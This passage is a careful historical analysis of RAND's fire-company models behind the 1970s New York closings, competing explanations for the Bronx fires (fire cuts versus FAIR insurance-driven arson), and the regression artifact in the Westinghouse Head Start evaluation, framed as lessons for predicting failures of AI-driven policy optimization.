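*ET* is the expected travel time, *A* is the district's area and *n* is the number of fire engines stationed there. λ is the hourly alarm rate. *ES* is the expected total service time per alarm, in hours, summed over all the engines that respond, so λ*ES* is the average number of engines busy. Kolesar estimated α, β and γ from New York data. α is the part of travel time that doesn't depend on how thinly the engines are spread, β converts the rest into minutes, and γ determines how steeply time rises as engines become scarcer. γ is 0.5 if time rises in proportion to distance, but closer to 0.25 if most trips are short.

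Suppose γ is 0.5 and a busy district has 10 companies. It receives five alarms an hour, and each takes up 0.8 company-hours, so on average four companies are busy and six are available. Closing one company leaves five available. The part of travel time that depends on distance rises by a factor of √(6/5), or about 10 percent.

Suppose that slower responses let more fires grow and spread, so that five companies are busy instead of four. Only four of the remaining nine are then available, and the increase is by a factor of √(6/4), or about 22 percent. With γ at 0.25, both increases would be roughly half as large, but the second would still be more than twice the first.

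An analyst who uses the formula has to supply λ, and nothing in the formula makes λ depend on *n*. Anyone who suspected such feedback could have entered a higher alarm rate and found the second figure with a desk calculator. A faster computer would not have produced that figure unless somebody had asked for it. The department did use the square-root law to estimate how many companies it would need if alarms increased, but it treated the increase as a forecast, not as a result of its own decisions. The example shows only what would follow if closing a company increased the work by a quarter, not whether anything like that happened in the Bronx.

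Feedback could also change which district should lose a company. The table compares the busy district with a quiet one six times as large. The figures are invented, and *k* is 0.5.

| Situation | Area in square miles | Companies | Busy on average | Average distance in miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy district, before | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.41 |
| One company closed | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0.45 |
| One closed, and more fires | 4 | 9 | 5 | 0.50 |
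| Quiet district, before | 24 | 10 | 1 | 0.82 |
| One company closed | 24 | 9 | 1 | 0.87 |

If the alarm rate stays the same, the busy district seems the better place to close a company. Its average trip grows by 0.04 miles, compared with 0.05 in the quiet district, and is still only about half as long as the quiet district's. But if the closing leads to more fires, the average trip in the busy district grows by 0.09 miles, and the quiet district would have been the better choice.

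Even without feedback, which company to close depends on the goal. If alarms take equally long to handle in both districts, the busy one has four times as many, so closing a company there adds more total travel time. An official who wants to minimize the city's total travel time would close the company in the quiet district, while one who wants to equalize average travel times would close the one in the busy district. The institute built a model around this choice. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) presents it as an inexpensive way to get a rough idea of how many companies each region should have. Green and Kolesar explain that managers could adjust a number in the model to set the balance between the lowest citywide average travel time and equal averages everywhere, then compare the results and choose.

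### Choosing a firehouse and sending the engines

A regional formula can show that a district could spare a company but not which one, so the team developed the firehouse-siting model. It used a computerized map of firehouses and alarm boxes, the street-corner devices people used to report fires, and estimated the travel time to each box from the nearest companies. An analyst could delete a firehouse, run the model again and see where companies would take longer to arrive.

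Most of that effect doesn't show up in a citywide average. When Swersey and his colleagues used the model in New Haven, they found that closing one engine company would add less than five seconds to the city's average wait, but about 45 seconds in the area around the closed firehouse.

The siting model assumes that every fire company is always in its firehouse. That was reasonable in New Haven, where the busiest company was out 4.5 percent of the time, but doubtful in the Bronx, where about half the companies were typically busy at eight o'clock on a summer evening, according to a RAND report that Wolfe quotes. The team developed the model in 1975, so it cannot have influenced the 1972 closings. The tools the analysts had then were the square-root law, the travel-time formulas and the simulation.

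The simulation was the first model the team built and the most detailed. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) describes it as a way to compare policies for stationing and dispatching companies. The computer generated alarms, sent available companies to each one under a chosen set of rules, kept them busy for a realistic time and recorded how far they had traveled.

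The simulation explained why a new fire company had failed to relieve an overworked one. In July 1967 the department put Engine 85, which cost about $600,000 a year, in the same firehouse as Engine 82, expecting to cut the older company's work in half. In 1968 Engine 82 was still the busiest engine company in the city, and Engine 85 was the second busiest. Alarms had increased everywhere, but the simulation also pointed to the department's dispatch policy, which was to send three engines and two ladders to an alarm if they were free, and at least one of each if they weren't. In the South Bronx they often weren't free, so Engine 85 spent much of its time as the second or third engine at trash fires and false alarms that would otherwise have received only one.

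The same work showed that alarms often did not receive the traditional response of two ladder companies. Ignall, Kolesar and Walker found that if ladder companies were available a fraction *a* of the time, about *a*² of alarms received both. In one simulation of the South Bronx, ladder companies were available 62 percent of the time, and 34 percent of alarms received two.

The researchers did look for feedback, and they found that adding a company created extra trips because of the department's own dispatching rules. Their models left out feedback through the neighborhood, in which slower responses would lead to more fires.

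### November 1972

The main changes took effect in November 1972, when the city's budget was tight and alarms had fallen slightly. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975) reports that the Fire Department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also introduced "adaptive response", sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were less likely to be serious. One of the article's seven authors, Homer Bishop, worked for the department. The article puts the savings at more than $5 million a year, on a budget that Green and Kolesar give as $375 million. The project cost the city about $500,000 a year, less than a single fire company cost.

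The changes were more varied than a transfer of companies from poor districts to rich ones. According to Wolfe, the department closed the second of two engine companies in a Brooklyn firehouse and sent a different Brooklyn engine to Staten Island. It moved one Bronx engine elsewhere in the borough and renumbered a Bronx ladder company without moving it. Manhattan lost several units, one of which became a new ladder company in the Bronx.

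Adaptive response may have mattered more than the closings, because it affected so many alarms. In 1969 about half of the city's alarms were false or for burning rubbish, and only a fifth were for fires in buildings. Sending fewer companies reduces *ES* in Kolesar's formula. In the busy district of the earlier example, cutting *ES* from 0.8 company-hours to 0.6 would leave three companies busy instead of four. The district could then lose one of its 10 companies and still have six available, as before. The risk was that a dispatcher would send too few companies to a serious fire and have to call for more. A calculation of the first engine's travel time would not include that delay.

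The firefighters' union sued to stop the closings. According to its complaint, as recounted in the court's opinion in *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), the department had cut the regular response to an alarm box that August from three engines and two ladders to two of each. The complaint also said that since November 1969 a pilot program had sent only two engines and one ladder between 3 p.m. and midnight, mostly or entirely in "ghetto areas". The union claimed that losses, deaths and injuries had risen sharply as a result. The complaint gives only one side's case, but residents of the busiest districts experienced several reductions at once, including the closings.

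It is uncertain how much the models influenced the closings. Kolesar wrote that the recent changes were "based partially" on his formula, and Wolfe insists that RAND "was not in the room" when the department chose. Formally, the models were advisory. The advice became harder to separate from the decision after 1974, when the mayor's office demanded further closings and the department used the models to find the companies whose loss seemed least harmful. By 1978 it had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. Green and Kolesar acknowledge that openly political considerations also affected the choices, and say that the strength of the analysis helped the city defeat lawsuits from the union and the neighborhoods.

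Politics had also limited the choices the analysts could compare. They had noticed early on that the department kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock, although fires and false alarms peaked in the evening. They drew up several schedules that put more crews on duty at busy hours. The union opposed all of them, and all were dropped, so the city looked to save money by closing whole companies.

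### What a minute was worth

The department wanted fewer deaths and less damage, and travel time was a proxy for both. Deaths were too rare to use directly. In 1970, when the department was answering roughly 240,000 alarms a year, 310 people died in 245 fires. At that rate, a simulation run of 3,500 alarms would include three or four fatal fires, so chance would outweigh any difference between two plans. Many deaths also had little to do with where the firehouse was. Of the 62 children who died that year, 21 had been left alone.

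By contrast, analysts could calculate travel time for any plan, and the department could change it by moving a company. But a fire also grows before someone discovers and reports it, while a dispatcher sends the engines, and while the crew gets water onto it. According to the RAND report that Wolfe quotes, it was not unusual on peak evenings in 1968 for dispatching alone to take five minutes or more. That is longer than a two-mile drive would take by the four-city formula.

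In a 1975 article, published after the closings had begun, the researchers openly presumed that shorter response times would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Thomson (2012), a critic of the city's fire cuts, quotes the passage.

RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) tried to measure how response distance affected the severity of fires. It used records of 115,000 fires in New York buildings from 1968 to 1970 and counted a fire as serious if it had destroyed more than 15 percent of the contents. An estimated 3 to 7 percent of fires were already serious when the dispatcher sent the engines. The share that were serious when the engines arrived increased with distance in nine of the ten cases examined. In wood-frame and other nonfireproof buildings, it typically rose by about 5 percent per mile.

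The result supports the direction of the assumption, but the effect seems small. If the 5 percent increase is proportional, as the study's other percentages seem to be, an extra mile would raise the number of serious fires per thousand from 50 to 52 or 53. If it means five percentage points, the number would rise to about 100. In the invented example, closing a company added 0.04 miles to the average trip, which would increase the number of serious fires by about 0.2 percent on the first reading and about 4 percent on the second. The assumed feedback would increase the amount of firefighting by 25 percent. On either reading, an analyst worried about damage should have cared more about whether a closing would cause additional fires than about the extra distance to existing ones.

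The study compared fires at different distances from a firehouse, so other differences between neighborhoods may have affected its results. It also measured damage to contents, which is closer to what people care about than travel time, but it didn't measure deaths. Sixteen years later Swersey, who had worked on the New York project, and his New Haven colleagues wrote that attempts to find the value of a minute of response time had "not yielded valid, generalizable results", so they too used travel time. They knew of only one attempt to weigh the first engine's arrival against the second's, which gave the first twice the weight based on interviews with one New York fire officer.

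More recent estimates exist, at least for property loss. The Christian Regenhard Center (2019) found that each extra minute of response time added about $500 to the loss from a fire in a one- or two-family house and about $900 in an apartment. It also calculated that three people going door to door to install and maintain smoke detectors, at a cost of less than $400,000, could prevent as much loss as a new fire company that cost more than $1 million and reached 3,000 households three minutes sooner. The comparison is rough because the estimate for smoke detectors is statistically weaker than the one for response time. But a model that scores plans by travel time leaves out the benefit of smoke detectors entirely, since they don't help fire companies arrive sooner.

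### What the analysts knew

The team's reports contain many of the warnings that critics later raised. In 1970, Carter and Ignall discussed the use of proxies and the difficulty of accounting for deaths. Another report, which Wolfe quotes, cautions that a simulation cannot recommend a change and can only describe what would happen if the department made one. Ignall, Kolesar and Walker note that they treated the simulation's accuracy as established, although the tests they mention had checked only whether its behavior looked plausible.

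Critics are partly right to complain that the researchers validated one model with another. The Bronx tests of the square-root law did this, but the stopwatch experiment measured real trips, and Kolesar and Blum also used some empirical data. The strongest tests showed that the models predicted travel well, but not whether travel was the right thing to predict.

Thomson objects to the rule for choosing which companies to close. The researchers looked for areas with "favorable response times" that could lose a company and still do as well as other areas of the same hazard. Thomson points out that such areas often have short response times because the city had earlier put companies where the fires were, so the rule can undo those earlier decisions. Thomson also compared fire and medical records from 2002 to 2010 with six closings in 2003 and 20 proposed in 2011. Twenty-one of the 26 were in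 or beside the areas with the most fires and medical calls. That pattern cannot prove that the same thing happened in 1972. The researchers compared areas of the same hazard to prevent it, but how well this worked depended on how finely the department graded hazards.

The fire department was still using the siting model in 2003, when Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six companies to save money. For one of them, Engine 204 in Brooklyn, the city expected the average time for the first engine to arrive to rise from 3 minutes 27 seconds to 4 minutes 27 seconds, according to the court's opinion in *Matter of Markowitz v Bloomberg*. The fire commissioner said that three months of data after the closings had confirmed the model's predictions. When Green and Kolesar visited the department's planners, they found a worn copy of the project's handbook on the shelf. Nobody running the model had training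 in operations research. The original program could give more weight to places with more fires, but that feature had stopped working, and nobody understood the old code well enough to restore it.

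## Did the fire-company closings cause the Bronx fires?

Between 1970 and 1981 the Bronx lost about 100,000 homes to arson and abandonment, a fifth of its housing, according to Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*. The damage was very uneven. Of the borough's 340 census tracts, areas of a few thousand people each, 38 lost at least half their homes in the 1970s and 206 had no net loss, according to census figures that Wolfe compiled. The city was closing fire companies in the same years, and its models could not show whether the closings led to more fires.

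### An epidemic of fires

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two epidemiologists, obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and began campaigning against the closings. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace 2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, compares the fires to a contagious disease. Burned and abandoned buildings lead to fires and abandonment in the buildings around them, so the affected area spreads while conditions inside it get worse.

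In the Wallaces' account, the contagion began in 1968, four years before the main closings. That year the firefighters' unions won 16 new companies through arbitration, mostly as second crews in overworked firehouses. In March 1970 Charles Kirby, the division chief in the South Bronx, wrote that the new companies would help absorb the increase in fires. He also warned that "fire is a large component of the decay cycle" and asked for better housing and sanitation. The Wallaces argue that the city then withdrew the protection that was holding the contagion back. It began sending fewer companies to many alarms in 1969 and closing or moving companies in 1972. In 1975 it cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five.

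New alarm boxes reduced the response further. They let a caller speak to a dispatcher, who sent only one engine if nobody spoke and later, at busy times, sent none. The Wallaces say many callers left before the dispatcher answered. Wolfe describes a trial in the South Bronx in which 190 of 196 silent alarms were false. The policy therefore saved many trips, but up to six of those alarms may have been real.

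The Wallaces' evidence is mainly that the cuts and the fires coincided. They found that the city had generally removed companies from areas with many fires, and that fires there then increased. According to Thomson, 27 of the 35 cuts in the 1970s were in the areas with the greatest need. But the city had stationed extra companies in those areas because fires were already rising there, and fires might have kept rising even without the cuts. Anyone who compared fires before and after a closing would mistake the effects of whatever had been driving the increase since 1968 for effects of the closing.

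Their criticisms of the models are more varied. In 1980 they attacked the project in the journal *Management Science*, in an article called *Rand-HUD Fire Models*. They objected that RAND had judged plans by calculated travel times instead of deaths, injuries and damage, and had tested its formulas only against a simulation. They also find fault with the stopwatch experiment, which did measure real trips. Of the 15 units that took part, 11 were in Lower Manhattan and none was an engine company. (Wolfe explains that the engines' odometers did not measure tenths of a mile.)

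Any arrangement of firehouses leaves some neighborhoods with longer-than-average response times, so the Wallaces' objection that planning by averages guaranteed poor service to many such neighborhoods also applies to the arrangement they defend. Their complaint about hazard classes is more serious. RAND sorted areas into seven classes and looked for cuts in those that did better than their class average, so a neighborhood put in the wrong class could lose its fire protection. The Wallaces found that RAND had put East Flatbush, Astoria and Riverdale in one class despite large differences in their housing and density.

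The Wallaces also found an undated memo, apparently from 1972 or 1973, in which Edward Ignall of the RAND team proposed using fire records to find out what a minute of response time was worth. They treat it as proof that the team knew it was acting unethically. It reads more like an ordinary research proposal. RAND did publish a study of distance and damage in 1977, but by then the city had been closing companies for nearly five years.

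Joe Flood's *The Fires* (2010) focuses more on how officials used the models than on the models themselves, although its subtitle says that "a computer formula" helped burn down New York. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* summarizes the story as a combination of a city short of money, a mayor and fire chief who believed that rational management could deliver more with less, and a RAND model that reassured them the cuts were sound. According to Wolfe, Flood also claims that O'Hagan protected politically powerful neighborhoods and had the analysts rerun the models when he disliked the results. She replies that people use simulations by running them repeatedly. This is true, but someone who wanted a particular answer would also rerun them.

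Some of Flood's numbers are weak. He reports that when one Bronx engine company lost its second crew, the remaining crew went to nearly twice as many working fires. That could happen without any increase in fires, since one crew was now doing the work of two. He also writes that one census tract went from 836 buildings in 1970 to nine in 1980. Wolfe checked the census and found 836 housing units there in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980.

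### Four rounds of closings

People who blame "the RAND cuts" often combine decisions that the city made for different reasons. Wolfe's lists make it possible to separate them.

| Round | Whole city | Bronx |
|---|---|---|
| November 1972 | Six companies closed, seven moved | One engine moved across the borough; one ladder company gained |
| Late 1974 | Eight closed, after the mayor had announced twelve | At least three closed |
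| July 1975 | 21 closed, all reopened within three weeks | One closed and reopened |
| November 1975 | Seven closed | None closed |

The Wallaces say that RAND's allocation model was the sole basis for the closings of 1972 and 1974, a stronger claim than Kolesar made about 1972. Either way, the mayor's office decided how much money to save, and the models could only help choose which companies to close.

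In July 1975 the city was nearly bankrupt and laid off 1,600 firefighters at once, which no model had recommended. It rehired about 700 of them within weeks, when state money arrived. During the fiscal crisis the department lost 19 percent of its workforce but only 7 percent of its fire companies.

From 1965 to 1977 the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five. Starting the count in 1965 makes the department's record look better, because it includes the expansion of the late 1960s. Also, the engine that moved in 1972 went from a busy area to the quieter Throgs Neck. Even so, the loss of a few companies is a small cause for the destruction of 100,000 homes. The smaller responses and smaller crews affected far more fires. If cuts in fire service did speed up the destruction, it was probably mostly through these two changes. RAND shares responsibility for the smaller responses, which came out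 of its analysis, but not for the layoffs.

The unions sued over both the 1972 and the 1974 closings, alleging that they targeted neighborhoods by race. The judges refused to halt the closings immediately but let the cases continue. The plaintiffs eventually dropped the suits, so the courts never decided whether the allegation was true.

### Planned shrinkage

The Wallaces believe the harm was deliberate. They cite a January 1970 memo by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon. Moynihan drew on RAND's figures for New York, blamed many fires on arson, and recommended a period of "benign neglect". But he was referring to public argument about race, and he did not propose withdrawing fire protection.

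They also cite Roger Starr, the city's housing administrator, who in 1976 proposed "planned shrinkage". This meant speeding up the loss of population in declining neighborhoods so that the city could concentrate its service cuts there. His proposal matched what the critics had suspected, but it came after the closings of 1972 and 1974. The city's 1969 master plan is stronger evidence for the critics. In it, planners predicted that people would leave two-thirds to three-quarters of the homes in the South Bronx within five years, and they welcomed the chance to replace housing with industry. Planners had therefore largely given up on the area's housing before the main closings, but this does not show that anyone chose which fire companies to close in order to empty the buildings.

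### The modelers' defense

Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980), in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, replied that the Wallaces were using a paper that barely mentioned New York as an occasion to repeat old allegations. More than thirty years later, Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, still presented the fire project as an example to follow and described the technical and other factors behind its "high impact". The Wallaces would readily agree that the project affected officials' decisions, but that doesn't show whether the decisions were good.

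Wolfe defends the department with figures on deaths. The Wallaces had projected 340 civilian deaths for 1976, but 289 people died. She also cites a study that found 5.4 deaths for every thousand fires in 1972–1978, down from 6.1 in 1958–1971. These figures are evidence against the idea that slower responses made each fire deadlier. They do not refute the main charge, though, because the number of deaths per fire does not measure any harm that came from having more fires.

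The department's counts of building fires are more useful. The Bronx had 10,937 in 1969, when the city was still adding companies, and 13,996 in 1976. By 1978 the number had fallen 28 percent, to 10,054. The Wallaces say that the companies closed in 1972 and 1974 never reopened, so fires declined without them. A shortage of buildings left to burn may have contributed, but the borough can hardly have lost 28 percent of its housing in two years. Rehiring is harder to rule out as a cause, since by the end of 1976 the department had rehired all but 83 of the firefighters it had laid off.

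### Buildings worth more burned

*Fighting Fire*, an excerpt from Ansfield's history *Born in Flames* (2025), attributes the fires instead to landlords who burned their buildings for the insurance.

In the 1960s insurers were abandoning poor city neighborhoods. A federal panel found in 1968 that more than 40 percent of businesses and nearly 30 percent of residents in high-poverty areas had too little insurance because they had trouble getting it. Congress responded that year with Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans, under which a state's insurers jointly covered owners whom the private market had refused. The plans were meant to end discrimination, and they did get people insured.

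The rules also made fires profitable. They barred the plans from considering local hazards such as crime or fire, to prevent discrimination by neighborhood. The insurers shared the losses, so no single company had much reason to be careful. Many plans also paid the cost of replacing a building, less depreciation, which in a declining area could far exceed its market price. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* describes a landlord who bought a building on Belmont Avenue for $5,000 and insured it for $250,000. In 1976, according to Metropolitics, he hired a handyman to burn it down with 17 families inside, but the handyman botched the job.

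Ansfield blames "a landlord impelled by the market and guided by the state" and calls the evidence unequivocal. Part of that evidence comes from buildings that nobody could profit from burning. Metropolitics reports that public housing in the Bronx almost entirely escaped the fires, although the same fire companies protected it. That comparison is imperfect because much public housing was newer and more fire-resistant than the tenements. The old apartment houses that the city took over for unpaid taxes in the late 1970s are a better comparison. Many were still occupied, and they also escaped the fires. But their owners had walked away instead of burning them, and the city acquired them when fires were already declining.

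The fires also subsided as arson became less profitable. New York's FAIR plan tightened its standards and began dropping some landlords in 1976 and 1977. A 1977 state law let local governments deduct unpaid property taxes from fire insurance payouts. The city's Arson Strike Force, founded in 1978, combined fire, tax and building records in an index that, Ansfield says, predicted with 80 percent accuracy whether a building would burn. The Strike Force then warned the owners of high-risk buildings that they were under surveillance. Ansfield gives most of the credit to tenants' groups, which had demanded action and helped carry it out.

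No one knows how many fires landlords set. Metropolitics gives 13,752 verified arsons in buildings for 1976, about a quarter of the city's building fires that year. Wolfe cites a fire chief who said investigators had confirmed only 3,600 to 4,600 arsons a year and guessed that arson's true share of fires was 25 to 40 percent. Not every arsonist was working for a landlord. But someone who wants an insurance payout has reason to destroy the whole building, so landlords may have caused a larger share of the lost housing than of the fires.

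### Three comparisons

Congress's auditors examined FAIR plans in 1978 and found no conclusive evidence that the plans encouraged arson. In *The Bronx Is Burning*, Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025) returned to the question with data on about 6,000 census tracts in 26 cities from 1950 to 1990. They counted how many homes in each tract were built before the Second World War.

They had no systematic records of who held FAIR policies. Even with such records, comparing insured buildings with others would have misled them, because owners turned to FAIR when private insurers thought their buildings were bad risks. So they looked for neighborhoods that private insurers had left before FAIR began. From city directories for 1940 and 1967, they mapped insurers' offices and gave each tract a score:

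M = Σ e^(−4d)

Here *d* is the distance in miles from the tract to each office. An office next door adds 1 to the score, and an office 0.75 miles away adds 0.05. If a tract's score dropped from 1940 to 1967, they treated the tract as a place where owners were likely to need FAIR insurance.

Their method, triple difference, makes three comparisons. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. They give the change in prewar homes per tract.

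| | Tracts insurers had left | Other tracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with FAIR plans | −450 | −120 | −330 |
| States without them | −120 | −100 | −20 |

The first comparison is of each tract before and after 1968, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the tract. The second is between tracts that insurers had left and others in the same cities, which removes changes that affected both kinds alike, such as a general move to the suburbs. Tracts that insurers had left might have declined faster anyway, so the third comparison is between states with a FAIR plan and states without one. The extra decline in such tracts in states without a plan shows what would probably have happened in the other states without FAIR. In the example, the estimated effect of FAIR is −330 − (−20) = −310, or 310 homes lost per tract.

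Their actual estimate was 313, about 29.8 percent of the average tract's prewar housing in 1950. The losses were in rental and multifamily buildings, with little effect on owner-occupied homes, as one would expect if landlords were responding to a payout. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis with law offices in place of insurers, so a general flight of professional firms is unlikely to explain the result.

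The method still assumes that the gap between the two kinds of tract would have changed equally in both groups of states, which nobody can test completely. The gaps did change similarly between 1950 and 1960. But the third comparison relies on tracts that insurers had left in states without FAIR plans, and these made up only 4 percent of the sample, or roughly 240 tracts.

About a third of the effect had appeared by 1970, before the main fire-company closings but also very soon after FAIR began in 1968. Ellen and colleagues point out that owners took up the policies quickly and that 13 of the states already had similar plans, some since the early 1960s. Another cause could also have contributed.

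Their evidence on fires is less precise. They estimate that after 1968, cities in states with FAIR plans had about 32 percent more building fires than otherwise expected, with a range of about 4 to 68 percent. The New Republic reports as a finding that FAIR led to 13,000 extra fires in New York State in a single year. That number is for New York City in 1978, and Ellen and colleagues got it by applying the national estimate in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

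### Room for both explanations

Ellen and colleagues did not test the effect of the closings. Their result holds when they leave out any one city, so New York's fire cuts cannot have produced it, but the cuts could still have had an additional effect there. They identified 286 tracts in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx that insurers had left. If each lost 313 homes because of FAIR, the total would be about 90,000 across the three boroughs, fewer than the Bronx alone lost. The fire cuts could account for some of the remaining losses, though New York's landlords may have responded to FAIR more strongly than average.

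A direct estimate of the closings' effect would have to compare neighborhoods that lost a company with similar ones that did not. RAND's rule might supply the comparison, since some areas must have fallen just above or just below the average for their hazard class, much like the hamlets near a rounding cutoff in Vietnam. The estimate would be imprecise because there were so few closings. RAND's 1977 study of distance and damage came closest to measuring the mechanism, but it covered fires from before the main cuts, so it could not show what happened once smaller crews were rushing from one fire to the next.

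The two causes could also have reinforced each other. Inflated insurance gave landlords a motive to burn their buildings, and cuts to the fire service may have made arson more profitable and less risky. A landlord gains less if firefighters arrive quickly and save most of the building, and he is more likely to be caught if someone investigates. During the fiscal crisis, the city cut its fire marshals, who investigate arson, to 35. Nobody can divide the blame exactly between causes like these.

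### Who was to blame

Most of the blame seems to lie with causes other than the model and the people who used it. The Bronx already had nearly 11,000 building fires in 1969. Even if the cuts caused every fire above that level in 1976, they would account for about 22 percent of that year's total. The cuts could have done more harm than this figure shows, by making fires larger or preventing a decline in their number. But the insurance rules and the withdrawal of money from old housing explain more of what happened, including why similar neighborhoods in other cities lost so many homes.

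City officials come next, because they decided how much to save, laid off firefighters, and closed companies without finding out whether this would lead to more fires, although Kirby had described fire as part of the cycle of decay. The model's share looks small. Its rule directed cuts toward neighborhoods with many companies, and its predictions of small increases in travel time made the cuts easier to defend. Without it, a department that needed to save money might well have chosen many of the same companies, since a firehouse with two crews is an obvious place to remove one.

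The claim that a computer model caused the Bronx fires therefore only weakly meets the first condition for predicting an AI failure, which is that the alleged cause produced the earlier failure. The FAIR insurance plans meet that condition much better, but they involved no optimization. Congress wanted more owners to have insurance, and by 1977 the plans had insured 5.7 million properties. An AI agent with the same goal could have recommended the same rules and reported a success, unless its analysis also covered how a landlord would respond to a policy worth fifty times the price of his building.

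## What did the War on Poverty evaluations get wrong?

President Johnson declared a War on Poverty in January 1964, and Congress created the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) that summer to lead it. Critics usually say that researchers misjudged existing programs, sometimes reporting failure based on comparisons that could not have detected success. Few accuse the OEO of letting a formula choose its programs.

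Mistakes like these matter for policy optimization because the optimizer relies on evaluations to estimate what each policy does. *Evaluating Project Head Start* (Barnow, 1973) gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose that $1,000 spent on Head Start, the preschool program for poor children, raises a child's test score by 1 point, and that $2,000 spent on kindergarten raises it by 5. Kindergarten then yields 2.5 points per $1,000, so an official who wants the most points for the money should choose it. But if the evaluation had understated Head Start's effect by 3 points, Head Start's true yield would be 4 points per $1,000, and the official would have chosen the worse program even though his arithmetic was correct.

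### The Westinghouse study

Head Start opened in the summer of 1965 as an eight-week program. It was so popular that its first-year budget grew from $17 million to $103 million. By 1968 the OEO was planning to follow children for seven years to find out whether the program worked. It also wanted a quick answer, so it hired the Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University to test children who had already left the program.

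The researchers drew 300 Head Start centers at random and screened 225 of them to find 104 that could take part. Of these, 75 had run summer programs and 29 had run full-year ones. For each center, they chose eight former Head Start children from the area in each of the first three grades. They matched these children with eight others in each grade who had been eligible but had not attended, using age, sex, race or ethnic group, and kindergarten attendance. All the children took tests of ability, achievement and attitudes.

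Children in the summer program did no better than the comparison children and sometimes did worse, while those in the full-year program did slightly better. According to Welfare Reform Academy's *Assessing the Evaluations of Early Childhood Education Programs*, the researchers called the summer program "ineffective in producing any persisting gains" and the full-year program "marginally effective". They recommended replacing summer programs with full-year ones and strengthening the full-year programs. ASPE's *Head Start*, a review by the planning office of the federal health department, describes larger gains among Black children and in central cities. In general, though, the full-year children's advantage appeared in first grade and seemed to fade by second or third.

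In February 1969, before the final report appeared in June, President Nixon told Congress that preliminary findings showed Head Start's long-term effect to be "extremely weak". He added that this should not discourage anyone, and he proposed more work on the first five years of life. Head Start survived, but people who doubted that government could help poor children could now cite a national finding.

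### How a harmless program can look harmful

A few weeks of preschool are unlikely to have made children less able. In 1970 Donald Campbell, the psychologist for whom Campbell's law is named, and Albert Erlebacher offered another explanation. Head Start took the neediest children, so the untreated children in the same neighborhood were probably more able on average to begin with. They argued that the usual corrections remove only part of this difference. What remains is a regression artifact, a false effect that appears when researchers match groups with different averages on an imperfect measure.

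Suppose that Head Start children come from a group that averages 90 on some test and the comparison children from one that averages 100. A researcher makes the comparison fair by choosing only children who scored 95. The test has a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences in ability and the rest is luck. A child from the lower group who scored 95 did better than most of that group, and part of the reason was probably good luck. A child from the higher group who scored 95 did worse than most, and probably had some bad luck. Neither child's luck should carry over to the next test, so each will tend to move back toward the average of his own group:

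expected later score = (1 − reliability) × group average + reliability × matched score

| | Head Start children | Comparison children |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 90 | 100 |
| Score at matching | 95 | 95 |
| Expected later score | 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 95 = 93.5 | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 95 = 96.5 |

In this example the program had no effect, but the Head Start children end up 3 points behind. This false harm equals the 10-point gap between the two groups' averages multiplied by the unreliable share of the test, 0.3. It would disappear if the groups had the same average or the test were perfectly reliable.

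The error has the same direction and expected size in any sample, so testing more children would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Barnow (1972), in *Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect*, simulated 2,000 children in two groups whose average abilities were 4 and 6, using a test with a reliability of 0.5 and a program with no effect. The formula predicts a false harm of 1 point. The standard statistical adjustment, which uses all the children instead of only those with equal scores, gave a false harm of 0.9955 points.

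The Westinghouse researchers had no test scores from before the program. They adjusted afterward for the families' social status, using an index that combined the education and occupation of the head of the household. The same arithmetic applies if social status is treated as a substitute for an earlier test, but social status measures a child's ability much less reliably than a test does. If its reliability were 0.3, the adjustment would remove only 3 points of a 10-point gap, and the other 7 would look like harm done by Head Start.

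Among first graders from two-parent families in the summer sample, the Head Start children's families had an average income of $5,049, against $5,859 for the comparison families, and they also had more children. The index did not include income, so the adjustment could have treated a poorer family and a richer one as equals.

### How the centers chose

Campbell and Erlebacher thought that only random assignment could reliably avoid the problem. Barnow showed that this view was too strong, because the size of the bias depends on how children got into the program. If a center admits every applicant who scores below a cutoff, a researcher who adjusts for that score will get the right answer, even though the groups differ. The adjustment also works if chance decides who gets in among families of the same social status. In one of Barnow's simulations, 90 percent of low-status children, half of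 middle-status children and 10 percent of high-status children entered the program, and the false effect was close to zero.

Anyone reanalyzing the Westinghouse data would therefore need to know how hundreds of local staff had chosen which children to admit. Some may have sought out the children who seemed furthest behind, which would make Head Start look worse than it was. Others may have admitted the children whose parents asked first, which would make the program look better than it was if those parents were unusually eager for their children to do well. Nobody recorded these decisions, and Barnow concluded that nobody could ever establish whether the data could give an unbiased answer. Rivlin similarly complained that nobody had organized social services in a way that would show which methods worked.

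Barnow's own reanalysis used data on individual children instead of neighborhood averages and added income, family size and other information. It suggested that Head Start had raised the scores of minority children and of white children from families headed by their mothers, but there was no evidence that the gains lasted. These results are more favorable to Head Start than the original ones but do not overturn them, and they are subject to the same uncertainty about admissions.

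Campbell was more confident in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the artifact "almost certainly" accounted for the apparent harm from summer Head Start, and he thought it had distorted the major evaluations of several other programs for disadvantaged people, including the Job Corps. The few studies that assigned children at random were much more encouraging.

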